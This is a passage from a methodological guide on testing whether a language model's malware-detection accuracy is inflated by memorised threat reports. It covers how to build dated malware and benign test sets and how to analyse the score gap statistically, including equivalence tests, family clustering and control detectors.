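When Bai and colleagues ignored the dates and split the samples at random, both classifiers identified the family of about 97% of samples correctly. On later samples of the same families, accuracy fell to between 8% and 33%. Neither classifier was trained on threat reports, so the drop must come from changes in the malware and from the small number of early samples for some families. A language model could show a similar drop on newer samples of old families without having memorised anything.

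Both classifiers grouped new families better than known ones in the 2020 and 2021 splits, and worse in the 2022 split. An evaluator therefore can't assume that new families are difficult, but these results don't prove that they are easy, because the new and known families contain different samples.

The table also shows that the mix of families depends on where samples come from. New families supplied 79% of the later samples in the 2020 split and 23% in the 2022 split, compared with 3% to 5% in *PhantomCall*. Part of the difference is due to the periods' different lengths. But Bai and colleagues also collected only samples that vendors had written about, and vendors have more reason to write about a new family than about the latest copy of an old one.

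### Removing near-duplicates

The next step is to remove copies. If the same program appears fifty times in one set, the model's answer about it counts fifty times. Slightly altered copies of archived programs can also be mistaken for newer samples.

Comparing file hashes catches only exact copies. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines ten datasets that turn malware into images, usually with one pixel for each byte, for image classifiers to sort. One of them, MalNet-Tiny, had already been deduplicated by file hash, yet 14.9% of its test images were identical to a training image. Two Android apps can differ only in their signing certificate and version number, which changes the hash but not the code. When Larson and Leach removed duplicate and near-duplicate images, accuracy fell by 8.4 points.

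Whether two samples count as duplicates depends on the form in which the model is given them. Larson and Leach compared pictures made from the files in MOTIF, a set of Windows malware, with lists of features taken from the same files. Near-duplicates made up 19.7% of the pictures but 2.2% of the feature lists, and removing them lowered accuracy only for the pictures. Anyone testing a language model should therefore look for duplicates in the decompiled code or behaviour reports that the model will be given.

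Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, show how much of a malware collection can be duplicate code. Their detector, S1Mal, is built on a language model that returns probabilities instead of text. They took most of their malware from BODMAS, a public collection of 57,293 Windows files first seen between August 2019 and September 2020, which is also the main dataset in *Trident*. They hashed only the executable sections of each file, which contain the code, and kept one file for each distinct hash. This removed 79.8% of the collection and left 11,562 files.

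A hash of the code still changes if the author alters a single instruction. Fuzzy hashes stay similar when a file changes slightly, so they catch more of these near-copies. *MARS* (2026), a system in which language models judge Windows and Linux programs, used fuzzy hashes to build its test set of 1,195 files. Its developers grouped files that scored at least 70 on a fuzzy-hash comparison, separately for each operating system and for malicious and benign files.

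*APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a dataset of malware from state-linked and other advanced hacking groups, goes further and defines duplicates as programs that do the same thing. It tests its method on programs altered by renaming registers, adding instructions with no effect and reordering blocks of code. The altered programs were run in a sandbox to check that their behaviour was unchanged. This definition suits a memorisation test because a report on one version would describe the others equally well.

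Each group of duplicates should take the date of its earliest member. If a group has members on both sides of the cutoff, the evaluator should drop the newer ones because they are not really new. Removing every newer file that resembles archived malware would go too far, since it would leave only the most unusual variants of old families, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

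### Matching source, file type and packing

Both sets should come from the same repository and be collected by the same rules. Different repositories contain different kinds of samples, as the contrast between AndroTruth and *PhantomCall* suggests. If the older samples came from a research dataset and the newer ones from MalwareBazaar, the two sets would differ in source as well as age.

File type matters because the tools that turn a file into text work better on some types than others. Basciano and colleagues limited their main comparison to programs and libraries compiled to machine code. They scored installers and programs written in .NET, Visual Basic or the scripting language AutoIt separately. A comparison across dates should use only one file type or have the same proportion of each type in the older and newer sets.

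Differences in packing can distort the comparison between old and new samples. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small piece of code that restores it when it runs. Decompiling the packed file recovers little except this added code, so the model has almost nothing to analyse. If 20% of the archived files and 40% of the newer ones are packed, recall may be lower on the newer set even if the model has memorised nothing.

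In AndroTruth, the ten largest families account for 52% of the samples, and the banking trojan Godfather alone for 14%, while 91 of the 187 families have fewer than ten samples. A random draw would mostly measure performance on a few large families, which might differ between the two periods. Taking the same number of samples from each family in both sets avoids this.

In *Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification in the Era of LLMs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the number of samples per family nearly equal. They tried to identify a file's family from its readable strings by searching a database of strings typical of each family. For each of 67 families on MalwareBazaar, they took 60 samples from before 2023, using 50 to build the database and 10 to fine-tune a language model. They tested on up to five samples per family from early 2024, 327 in all. Leaving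 out 2023 makes it less likely that a test file is a copy, released slightly later, of a file in the database.

Their best-performing method named the right family for 40% of the test samples. This result is little help in detecting memorisation, because every test family was an old one and all the older samples had gone into building the system, which left no archived test set to compare with. Chen and colleagues also removed clearly packed files from the older samples, but describe no such filter for the test set. Removing these files made sense for their purpose, since packed files contribute few useful strings to a database. In a comparison between periods, filtering only the older samples could make the newer ones harder to identify.

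### Benign files from both periods

Each period needs its own benign files, as the second *TESSERACT* constraint requires. Without them, a model could score well in both periods by flagging almost everything. *Trident*'s test on malware from 2026 includes no benign files from that year, so it can't rule this out.

Benign samples are hard to get, partly because of copyright. Much benign software is commercial, and its licence doesn't allow researchers to share copies, whereas malware authors can't realistically enforce their copyright. Public datasets such as BODMAS therefore include the malware itself but only hashes and extracted features for the benign files. That isn't enough for a language model, which needs code or a behaviour report to read.

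*Trident* got around this by using the hashes to download existing behaviour reports from VirusTotal. After filtering, it had reports for 87% of the malware in BODMAS but only 53% of the benign files. Those benign files may well have been run in a sandbox because they looked suspicious, so they may not be typical of benign software.

The other obstacle is that benign files lack dates. Nobody publishes a report when a harmless program appears, and people may not upload it to VirusTotal for years, if ever. Basciano and colleagues collected 198,461 benign files from package collections, a Windows installation image and the contents of installers. They divided the malware by first-seen date but the benign files by software component, which keeps versions of the same program together. This is a sound way to avoid testing a detector on another version of a program it trained on, but it doesn't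 produce an older and a newer benign set.

Their pilot test shows what can happen when malicious and benign files have different ages. They measured how well the year in the compile timestamp, with no other information, separated malware from benign files. The measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one:

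AUROC = P(malicious scores higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

A value of 0.5 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The year alone reached 0.83, and the name of the build tool reached 0.78 to 0.80. A detector trained on these files could have scored well by learning when programs were built, and its performance would change as soon as newer malware arrived.

A language model can learn this shortcut from labelled examples in the prompt or in a collection that it searches. If it sees no labelled examples, it can't learn the shortcut from the test data. A control detector can also learn it from labelled examples. This is a conventional detector that the evaluator runs on the same samples to find out whether one period is harder.

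Android researchers are better off because the AndroZoo repository holds dated malicious and benign apps and gives academics access to the files. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used it to build *LAMDA*, a dataset of about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, with no data for 2015. They aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps a year and kept the distribution across months. But they found only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025, so the dataset has little malware from the years that matter most for testing a recent model.

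For Windows and Linux, package managers are probably the best source of benign files. Their software is free to download, and many record when each version came out. *MARS* took its benign Linux files from Debian packages. An evaluator could take one version of a program from before the cutoff and another from after the model's release, so that the two benign sets contain the same programs. Some programs should be entirely new, because a model may recognise a well-known program in any version and call it harmless for that reason. The benign set also needs packed programs and installers, which *MARS* includes, or the model could get the right answers by treating packing as a sign of malware.

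### Waiting for labels to settle

Haque and colleagues measured how much labels change as malware ages. They called an app malicious if at least four of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest. They then compared the stored results with current ones. The number of detections had risen by more than half for 78% of the malicious apps from 2013 and 7% of those from 2022. Of the apps from 2017 that were originally labelled malicious, 5.2% now have no detections, though in most years the share was below 1%.

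A fixed threshold for how many scanners must flag a file selects different kinds of malware in the two periods. The older set includes difficult samples that scanners took years to recognise, while the newer set contains mainly samples that several scanners recognised immediately. This makes the newer set easier and could hide a drop in accuracy on files whose answers the model hasn't memorised. If past scan results are available, the evaluator can label every file from its results at the same age, such as three months after it first appeared.

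Waiting for a vendor's report gives better labels but takes longer. All the samples in AndroTruth eventually appeared in a report. Of these, 11% appeared within 30 days of reaching VirusTotal, 29% within 90 days, and 28% only after more than a year. About 6% appeared in a report before anyone submitted them to VirusTotal, so the evaluator has to check for earlier reports even when the first-seen date is recent.

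Family names need particular care because an error can put a sample in the wrong cell. Bai and colleagues compared their report-based names with those from AVClass2 and ClarAVy, two tools that combine the scanners' labels. AVClass2 disagreed with the reports on 43% of the samples it named, and ClarAVy on 37%. The tools agreed on a name that contradicted the report for a quarter of the samples they both named. Some of these conflicts are only differences in naming, but others could lead an evaluator to count a new family as an old one. For example, ClarAVy labelled 145 samples of Godfather as its older ancestor, Cerberus.

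Labels can also go wrong when a dataset's creators process the files. The public dataset SBAN offers the same programs as binary, assembly and source code, with labels and supporting evidence that a language model helped to produce. Folkertsma (2026) tried to use SBAN's MalwareBazaar entries for a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations*. The source code was missing from 20.5% of those entries, sometimes replaced by a request to paste it in, yet the entries still had labels and evidence.

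Folkertsma then had a language model, Qwen3.5 9B, check 1,000 of the remaining entries, half labelled malicious and half benign. The model marked about 59% of the labels as wrong, including 98% of the malware labels. (The thesis once says that 98% were "correctly" labelled, but its other figures show that this should be "incorrectly".) After going through more than 10,000 entries, Folkertsma had only 121 usable malware samples.

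The judge was a small model and may have made many mistakes. It gave the same answer in three runs for about 99% of the entries, but that shows only that it was consistent. It also saw only the source code and the evidence, so it could reject a correct label if the malicious part of a program had been lost in processing. Such a sample would be as bad for a test of language models as a mislabelled one, because the model under test would see the same incomplete code. The processing had also changed the files' hashes, so Folkertsma couldn't look up the originals on MalwareBazaar. An evaluator who wanted their first-seen dates would have the same problem, which is a good reason to keep the original hash with every sample.

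### Removing clues from the input

The evaluator must also clean the text given to the model. The *Trident* team removed nine fields from each behaviour report, including scanner verdicts, tags and matched detection signatures. Basciano and colleagues removed antivirus results, hashes, file names and timestamps from their text descriptions. They also replaced years and the folder paths left over from building the program with neutral placeholders, and deleted words that revealed the compiler.

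A year can show the model whether a file is older than its training data. Archived samples usually have more scanner verdicts and tags than newer ones, so leaving the verdicts and tags in would favour the archived set.

One reason to keep the malware's own distinctive strings is that analysts will see them when they use the model in practice. Removing them all also gives the model less chance to use what it has memorised, so the test may find no difference between the periods. A reasonable compromise is to remove dates and everything that repositories and scanners have added, but keep the program's own strings. Whatever the evaluator decides, the same rules must apply to both sets.

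Failures of the analysis tools need the same treatment. Basciano and colleagues gave the model no description of a program if one of the tools had produced no record, because a failed analysis would otherwise look like a program with nothing suspicious in it. Old malware also often does little in a sandbox today because the servers it contacts have gone offline, so it is fairer to use behaviour reports made soon after each sample first appeared, provided the same type of sandbox produced them.

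### A plan for a small test

The invented model from the sorting example has a knowledge cutoff of 31 January 2026 and a release date of 15 June 2026. An evaluator who wants to know whether it can tell malicious Windows programs from benign ones could use about 800 files:

| Cell | Dates | Number of files |
|---|---|---|
| Archived malware, old families | First seen and described from November 2024 to October 2025 | 150: five from each of 30 families |
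| Newer malware, old families | First seen from 16 June to 31 August 2026 | 150: five from each of the same 30 families |
| Newer malware, new families | First seen from 16 June to 31 August 2026, family first described after 15 June | Up to 60: at most three from each of 20 families |
| Benign programs, older versions | Released from November 2024 to October 2025 | 200: one from each of 200 programs |
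| Benign programs, newer versions | Released from 16 June to 31 August 2026 | 200: one from each of the same 200 programs |
| Benign programs, entirely new | First released from 16 June to 31 August 2026 | 50: one from each of 50 programs |

All the malware comes from MalwareBazaar, and all the programs are compiled to machine code. The evaluator finalises the labels at the end of November 2026, which gives scanners and vendors at least three months to examine the newest files. Qian and colleagues allowed a year, but after a year the model might no longer be in use. Because the wait is shorter here, the evaluator should require a published report for the new families or have an analyst examine the files.

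Samples from new families will take the most work to find. If they make up 3% to 5% of all samples, as in *PhantomCall*, finding 60 means examining roughly 1,200 to 2,000 distinct files. If four files in five are duplicates, as in BODMAS, that means downloading 6,000 to 10,000. The search may still turn up only eight or ten new families, in which case it is better to report the result for each family than to fill the cell with more files from the same few.

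The evaluator should exclude:

- malware first seen or first described between 1 November 2025 and 15 June 2026, and any family whose first description falls in that period;
- newer files that are near-duplicates of anything public before 16 June 2026, and all but one file from every other group of near-duplicates;
- files that one, two or three scanners flag, unless a published report or an analyst settles the matter;
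- samples whose family has conflicting names that the evaluator can't reconcile;
- packed files that the tools can't unpack, and files for which the decompiler fails.

The evaluator should make all these choices before running the model and record how many files each rule removes from each cell. If 10% of the archived malware and 40% of the newer malware are removed because unpacking failed, the remaining newer files are an unusually easy selection, even if both cells end up with 150 files.

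## Comparing the two scores statistically

Once the model has judged every file, the evaluator has one recall score for the archived malware and another for the newer malware. A gap between them is hard to interpret because memorisation is only one possible cause and because, with a few hundred samples, much of the gap could be due to chance.

### What the gap consists of

Recall on the archived samples has two parts. One is the model's ability on those samples, meaning the recall it would have had if its training data had contained nothing about them. The other is a memorisation bonus, m, which is whatever the model gained from having that information. The newer samples offer no such bonus:

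archived recall = ability on archived samples + m

newer recall = ability on newer samples

gap = archived recall − newer recall = m + d

Here d is the difference in difficulty, the model's ability on the archived samples minus its ability on the newer ones. It is positive if the archived samples are easier. The test measures only the gap. A three-point gap could come from a three-point bonus and no difference in difficulty, or from no bonus and archived samples that are three points easier. The gap could also be zero despite a four-point bonus, if the newer samples are four points easier.

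If both sets contain the same old families, m covers only what the model memorised about particular files.

*LeakScale* (2026), a study that deliberately exposes models to benchmark material, argues that observational evidence usually lacks the counterfactual, which here is the same model without the exposure. This makes the effect of exposure hard to isolate. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) compare a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on reworded versions, and treat the difference as the effect of exposure plus any effect of the rewording itself.

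The difference in difficulty can easily be larger than any plausible bonus. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examined HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the right ending for a passage. Models that served as the clean baseline still scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on paraphrases, because paraphrasing made the endings harder for every model. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark about online discussions, took its old threads from Stack Exchange between 2008 and 2018 and its new ones from Hacker News in early 2026. Models did no better overall on the old threads, but the two websites may differ in difficulty, so this result is weak evidence about m.

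### How much chance there is in a three-point gap

Suppose a model detects 470 of 500 archived samples and 455 of 500 newer ones. Its recall is 94% in one period and 91% in the other, a gap of three points. A different 500 samples from the same months would have given slightly different figures, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for answers that are either right or wrong:

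standard error of a recall p = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The samples in the two periods are different, so the squared errors add up:

standard error of the gap = √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 500) = 0.0166, or 1.66 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which here gives −0.3 to 6.3 points. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap.

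The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But it also includes a gap of six points, so the result doesn't show that the two recalls are equal. The near-equal recalls in *Trident* need an interval for the same reason.

Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, reports that 108 articles in one journal contained the words "no effect". Almost all of them based the claim solely on a nonsignificant result.

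It helps to work out in advance how large a gap the test could detect. A test's power is its chance of finding a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. This requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, the rule Xiao and Cheng also used. With 500 samples in each period and recall in the low nineties, the smallest gap the test would reliably detect is about five percentage points.

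These formulas become unreliable when a cell is small and the model makes few mistakes. If the model caught 57 of 60 samples from new families, the formula would give an interval of 89.5% to 100.5%, even though recall can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives 86.3% to 98.3%. In an exact check of a related case, with 50 questions of which few showed any difference, Opoku and Banahene found that the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 91% of the time.

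### Testing whether the scores are close enough

An evaluator who wants to show that two scores are practically the same needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that will count as negligible. The standard procedure is then to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap below the negative margin and the other to rule out a gap above the positive margin. The scores count as equivalent only if the data rule out both.

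With a margin of two points, the example passes the test against −2 but fails the test against +2. The observed gap of three points is five points above −2, or about three standard errors, and the test requires only 1.645. But the observed gap is also above +2, so the data can't rule out a true gap of two points or more.

There is a shortcut that gives the same answer. Two scores are equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. Lakens combines this with the ordinary significance test to get four possible outcomes. With a two-point margin, invented results for each could look like this:

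| Gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.6 | −1.3 to 1.9 | Equivalent |
| 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 2.6 to 7.4 | Different |
| 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Different, but by less than the margin |
| 3.0 | 0.3 to 5.7 | −0.3 to 6.3 | Undetermined |

The last row is the worked example. The third row describes a real difference that is too small to matter, so it isn't contradictory. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports several such results. Twelve models did equally well in both languages within a margin of ten points, but a separate test on matched puzzles found a significant difference, of at most 4.8 points, for four of them.

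A ten-point margin suited *NOLLI* because it matched the tolerance of the benchmark's difficulty levels. It would be far too wide for a memorisation test, since a model that gained nine points from memorisation could pass. The margin should depend on the consequences of an error. For a company that receives 10,000 malicious files a month, a two-point drop in recall means 200 more missed files each month. The evaluator also has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, to avoid the temptation to pick one that the result satisfies. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

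### How many samples an equivalence test needs

A two-point margin requires many more samples than most malware studies have. Suppose true recall is 94% in both periods, so the true gap is zero. With n samples in each period, the standard error (SE) of the gap is √(2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / n).

The 90% interval extends 1.645 SE on each side of the observed gap. To fit inside the margin, the observed gap must therefore be within 2 − 1.645 SE points of zero. Chance alone keeps it within 1.28 SE of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, these two distances must be equal:

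2 − 1.645 SE = 1.28 SE

SE = 2 / 2.93 = 0.683 points

n = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / 0.00683² ≈ 2,400

The requirement changes quickly with the margin, since halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. Lower recall also increases it:

| Margin | Samples per period at 94% recall | Samples per period at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,700 | 27,400 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 6,850 |
| 3 points | 1,070 | 3,050 |
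| 5 points | 390 | 1,100 |

These numbers apply only if the true gap is exactly zero. If the gap were one point, the two-point test would need around 7,000 samples per period, because it would have to distinguish a one-point gap from a two-point gap.

Singh's formula would give about 1,740 samples for the two-point margin. It uses 0.84 where the calculation above uses 1.28, and the 0.84 allows for a failure on only one side. With 1,740 samples, the two-sided test would pass only 60% of the time even if the true gap were zero. That sample size is right for a one-sided question, such as whether the archived score is less than two points above the newer one. This is a reasonable test for an evaluator who cares only about an inflated archived score.

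Singh's tables also list much lower sample-size requirements for two models answering the same questions, typically around a quarter of those for separate samples, because much of the variation between questions cancels out. These lower requirements don't apply to a comparison across dates, since each malware sample belongs to only one period. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the US law school admission test, used a two-point equivalence margin on a set of 1,037 questions. For the official test, with 77 questions, it reported only significance tests because the sample was too small for an equivalence test. Malware evaluators with a few dozen new samples should also report only significance tests, and say that equivalence is undetermined.

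### Samples from the same family

The calculations so far have treated every sample as independent evidence. But if a model recognises one AsyncRAT sample by how it contacts its server, it will probably recognise the next nine variants too. Those ten successes provide less evidence than ten successes on unrelated malware.

The within-family correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if success on one member says nothing about success on another, and 1 if the model catches either all of a family or none of it. With k samples from each family, the effective number of samples is

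effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For 500 samples in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 500 / 3.7, or about 135. The standard error of the three-point gap rises from 1.66 to 3.2 points, and the 95% interval is now −3.3 to 9.3 points.

The correlation of 0.3 is assumed, but it is realistic. Miller measured the same effect on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Standard errors that allowed for the grouping were 1.88 times as large as those that didn't, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, they were three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

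The evaluator doesn't have to know ρ. The bootstrap, for example, draws new sets at random from the existing results and recalculates the gap each time. It must draw whole families so that related samples stay together. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) did this with research topics. Its 624 forecasting tasks covered 52 topics at 12 dates each, and each of its 10,000 random draws took whole topics, with all 12 dates included.

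Accounting for correlation within families makes the two-point margin almost unattainable. With ten samples per family and a within-family correlation of 0.3, the number of samples required rises from 2,400 to about 8,900, from some 890 families. AndroTruth contains 187 families. A five-point margin would require about 1,430 samples from 143 families, which is a large but feasible project.

The small test planned above has five samples from each of 30 old families in each period. At the same correlation, its 150 samples per period are equivalent to about 68 independent ones, and it would reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Because both periods contain the same families, the evaluator can calculate a gap within each family, average the 30 gaps and divide their standard deviation by √30 to get the standard error. This removes the noise from families that are hard in both periods.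 If the family gaps had a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval would extend about 4.5 points on each side of the average.

Running the model several times on each sample also helps a little, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions vary widely in difficulty, four runs per question halve the variance of the score. The evaluator should first average the runs for each sample, since counting them as extra samples would make the interval far too narrow. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to reduce this noise.

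### Subtracting the change in difficulty

More samples make the estimate of the gap more precise, but they don't separate m from d. To separate them, the evaluator needs the control detector, which can't have memorised threat reports because it wasn't pretrained on public text.

Suppose the model's recall is 94% in both periods, while the control's rises from 88% to 92%:

| | Archived samples | Newer samples | Archived minus newer |
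|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 94% | 0 |
| Control detector | 88% | 92% | −4 |

The control did four points better on the newer samples, which suggests that they are easier. A model without a memorisation bonus should have improved too. It didn't, so the estimate of the bonus is

m = 0 − (−4) = 4 points

This is a difference-in-differences estimate, a method from economics. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to measure how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text. They measured how the model's predictions of a batch of text changed after it trained on that batch, then subtracted the change over the same steps on text held out of training. They found that larger models memorise more strongly and for longer. They had copies of each model saved throughout its training and a record of the order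 of the training data. Someone testing a commercial model has neither, so they have to compare across detectors and periods instead.

The four-point estimate is quite uncertain because it combines the errors of four recalls. With 500 samples in each period, the 95% interval would be −0.7 to 8.7 if the two detectors made unrelated mistakes. If they tend to miss the same files, with a correlation of 0.3, the interval narrows to about 0 to 8. Allowing for malware families would widen it again. An equivalence test on m with a two-point margin would need roughly 4,400 to 6,300 independent samples per period, about twice as many as a test on the gap alone.

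### When the control is misleading

The subtraction is valid only if time affects both detectors equally, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Here it means that without memorisation, the model's recall would also have risen by four points.

The assumption can fail when the two detectors use different inputs. The control might use features of the file, such as section names and the proportion of compressed data, while the language model reads a behaviour report. If malware authors switch to a packer with unusual section names, the control will detect the newer files more easily, but the behaviour reports will look the same. The estimated four-point bonus would then come from the change of packer, not from memorisation. A packer that makes the newer files harder for the control to detect would cause the opposite error and could hide a real bonus. It's therefore best to give the control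 the same text as the model, for example by training a simple classifier on the words in the behaviour reports.

Another problem is that concept drift may affect the control more than the language model, in which case subtracting the control's whole decline would underestimate m. One solution is to train the control twice, each time on files from the same length of time before the test period. Neither version should train on any test samples.

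The choice of scale can also change the result. Recall has less room to improve near 100%, so an easier set of files may raise a recall of 88% by four points but one of 94% by less. Using odds instead of percentage points accounts for this. The control's odds of detecting a sample rose from 88:12 to 92:8, a factor of 1.57. Dividing the model's odds on the newer files, 94:6, by the same factor gives an expected recall of 90.9% on the archived files, so the bonus would be 3.1 points instead of four. If a conclusion changes with the scale, the evidence for it is weak.

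Opoku and Banahene suggest widening the interval to allow for such doubts. They assume that their control may misjudge the effect of rewording by up to some amount, extend the interval by that amount on both sides, and report results for several amounts chosen in advance. In the malware example, allowing for an error of two points would turn an interval of 0 to 8 into one of −2 to 10. In a simulation with 800 questions in each set and a true mismatch of five points, intervals that allowed for no mismatch contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time.

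Their controls also had only 40 to 60 questions, compared with 200 in the sets they were checking, and this accounted for most of the uncertainty in their results. An evaluator of malware detection can avoid this problem by running the control on every sample.

Comparing results on well-known and obscure malware could work without a control detector. If a model has memorised threat reports, it should do especially well on archived families that vendors wrote about extensively, and this advantage should disappear on newer samples. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applied this idea to prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and used trading volume to measure prominence. Four Claude models forecast prominent events at least as well as obscure ones before their cutoffs, but did worse on the prominent events afterwards. For malware, the number of public reports on each family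 could replace trading volume. This comparison assumes that well-known and obscure families become harder or easier at the same rate.

### Other language models as controls

A different approach is to ask how other language models score on the same two sets. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, developed a method for this. It compares a model's score on a public benchmark with the score one would expect from its performance on a similar reference benchmark. It works in four steps:

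1. Run a group of reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the public score from the reference score. This accounts for one benchmark being harder than the other.
3. Look up the tested model's reference score on the curve, and subtract the predicted public score from its actual one. The result, δ, is the estimated inflation.
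4. Repeat the calculation on random draws of both the questions and the reference models, to find out how uncertain δ is.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the public one. It actually scores 72% on the public benchmark, so δ is 35 points. They tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. When they compared scores on the original questions with scores on newly generated ones, the method identified 98% of these models, and its estimates closely matched the true inflation. They also estimated that Mistral 7B, a public model, scored about eight points too high on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

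For malware, the archived samples would serve as the public benchmark and the newer samples as the reference benchmark. Suitable reference models are hard to find. If the reference models all trained on the same vendors' reports, the curve will include the usual score gain from memorisation, and δ will show only whether the tested model memorised more than they did. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

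Better references would be models whose cutoffs predate both sets. GPT-4o-mini, whose cutoff is October 2023, could not have memorised reports on malware from 2025. But such models are older and weaker. Xiao and Cheng had this problem when they tried to separate exposed from unexposed models by date. In a set of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks had no unexposed model. In a larger set of 69, the few unexposed models were so much weaker that the estimated effect on GSM8K changed sign depending on how they averaged it. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

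A comparison of two models is harder to interpret when one has a later cutoff. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measured how far one model outperformed another at predicting people's choices, such as which BBC stories were most read, and compared that advantage on items from up to 2023 and from 2024 onwards. None of five tasks showed a larger advantage on the older items. However, the second model relied on a judge with a later cutoff, so the result bears only on memorisation by the first. The intervals were also wide. On a task about mathematics solutions, the 95% interval for the difference was −0.136 to 0.116 despite 4,864 older items, because there were only 338 newer ones. A malware evaluator with thousands of archived samples but few new ones has the same problem, since the smaller set largely determines the precision.

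### Fixed thresholds and false positives

Equal recall in both periods is weak evidence of generalisation if the model flags files as malware more readily in one of them. If a detector scores each file and flags those above a threshold, the evaluator should set the threshold once, on separate files, and use it for both periods. Choosing a new threshold for each period could make the recalls equal regardless of what the model had memorised.

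A language model that answers only "malicious" or "benign" has no visible threshold, but its prompt has a similar effect. The rules for reading its answers also affect its score. In a small experiment by Singh, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's score on GSM8K from 23% to 57% on identical output. Opoku and Banahene found that their length limit had cut off 30% of one model's answers. With a higher limit and a more flexible rule for reading answers, its score rose from 71% to 93%. If newer malware produces longer behaviour reports and longer answers, a length limit could lower recall on the newer malware and look just like memorisation.

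The false positive rate needs its own comparison. Suppose recall is 94% in both periods, but the model flags 4 of 200 older benign files and 10 of 200 newer ones. The observed false positive rate has risen from 2% to 5%, so recall may have held steady only because the model now flags more files. The 95% interval for the increase is −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points, which includes zero, so 200 benign files per period are too few to be sure that the underlying rate rose.

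An increase of that size would matter in practice. If one file in 100 is malicious, 32% of flagged files are really malware when the false positive rate is 2%, but only 16% are when it is 5%. Pendlebury and colleagues describe this base-rate problem as a known reason that recall and false positive rates can mislead when most files are benign. The F1 score also depends on the proportion of malware, so F1 scores from different periods are comparable only if that proportion is the same.

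If the detector provides scores, the evaluator can also compare recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, or compare the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. These measures show whether the detector separates malware from benign files equally well in both periods, even if its scores have shifted up or down.

### Scores by month

Splitting the samples into two periods discards information about when performance changed. Suppose recall starts at 97% and falls by half a point every month for a year, with the model's cutoff in the middle. Recall averages 95.75% over the first six months and 92.75% over the last six, a three-point gap, even though it fell no faster at the cutoff than at any other time.

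The area under time, which Pendlebury and colleagues proposed for measuring how well detectors age, reduces a series of monthly scores to one number. It averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f₍N−1₎ + f₍N₎)/2] / (N − 1)

where f₁ to f₍N₎ are the scores for N months. A detector that was always right would have an AUT of 1. This is useful for comparing two detectors over the same period, but it hides the shape of the decline:

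| Monthly recall | Pattern | AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 92%, 92%, 92%, 92%, 92% | No change | 0.92 |
| 96%, 94%, 92%, 90%, 88% | Steady decline | 0.92 |
| 96%, 96%, 92%, 88%, 88% | Sudden drop | 0.92 |

Only the sudden drop would suggest memorisation, and then only if it came around the model's cutoff. A trend test can distinguish the three patterns. A simple version fits the equation

log-odds of detection = a + b × month + c × (1 if after the cutoff, otherwise 0)

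to the individual samples. Here b measures gradual change and c a sudden change at the cutoff. Drift should appear mainly in b, and a memorisation bonus should make c negative. The evaluator can add a control detector to the equation to check whether its performance drops at the same time. (The team behind S1Mal also used a trend test.)

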